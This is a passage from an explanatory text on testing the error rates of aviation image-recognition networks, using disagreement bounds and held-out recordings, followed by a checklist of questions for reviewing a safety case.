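Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so developers can use large numbers of unlabelled images collected in service. Suppose the old network's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the two networks disagree on 80 of 100,000 images. The new network's error rate is then at most about 1.8 in 1,000, ignoring sampling error in the disagreement rate.

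Labelling only those 80 images gives a better comparison. If the new network is right on 50 of them and the old one on 30, the new network makes 20 fewer errors per 100,000 images, but it also makes 30 that the old one does not. If those 30 errors involve runway signs, the new network could be more dangerous despite its better average.

The testers can also run the new network on their stored recordings of approaches, as long as the developers have not used them for training. If they reuse the recordings many times, one precaution against fitting the networks to the test is for a separate team to keep the recordings secret and report only "pass" or "fail". Over ten rounds, the developers' choices can then depend on the recordings in only a limited number of ways, which lead to at most 1,023 possible networks. The union bound gives

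n ≈ ln(1,023 / 0.05) / 0.0002 ≈ 50,000 approaches

without a miss to keep the overall risk of passing a network that exceeds Pai's budget below 5%. That is about three times as many as for a single network, but far fewer than the 150,000 needed for ten separate tests of 15,000. The testers still have to replace old recordings when signs, airports or weather patterns change.

### Questions for a reviewer

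EASA suggests that authorities ask about a system's purpose, limits, human role, data, validation evidence and monitoring before they discuss how to approve it. A reviewer could ask the following questions about a safety case that depends on an average error rate.

1. What happens if the component gives a wrong answer or none, and who or what is the backup?
2. What is the acceptance criterion, who chose it, and did they choose it before seeing the test results?
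3. Does each limit apply to an image, an approach, a flight or an hour, and do the conversions between them make sense?
4. Which conditions does the claim exclude, and what prevents the system from operating in them?
5. Where did the test cases come from, and how do their proportions compare with recent records of actual use?
6. How many of the cases are independent, and did the testers decide in advance when to stop?
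7. Is the reported rate a best estimate or an upper confidence bound?
8. Who checked the labels, including those that agreed with the network?
9. Did the testers count failures over whole demands, or did they calculate them from errors on single inputs?
10. In which situations, and for which groups of people, is the error rate highest, and how severe are the errors there?
11. Where does the fault tree multiply probabilities, and what evidence shows that those failures are independent?
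12. How often does each safeguard catch the particular errors it is there to catch?
13. Which assumption would raise the failure rate most if it were false, and how likely is that?
14. Is the version going into service exactly the one that the testers examined?
15. Who will monitor the system in use, and what result would make them withdraw it?
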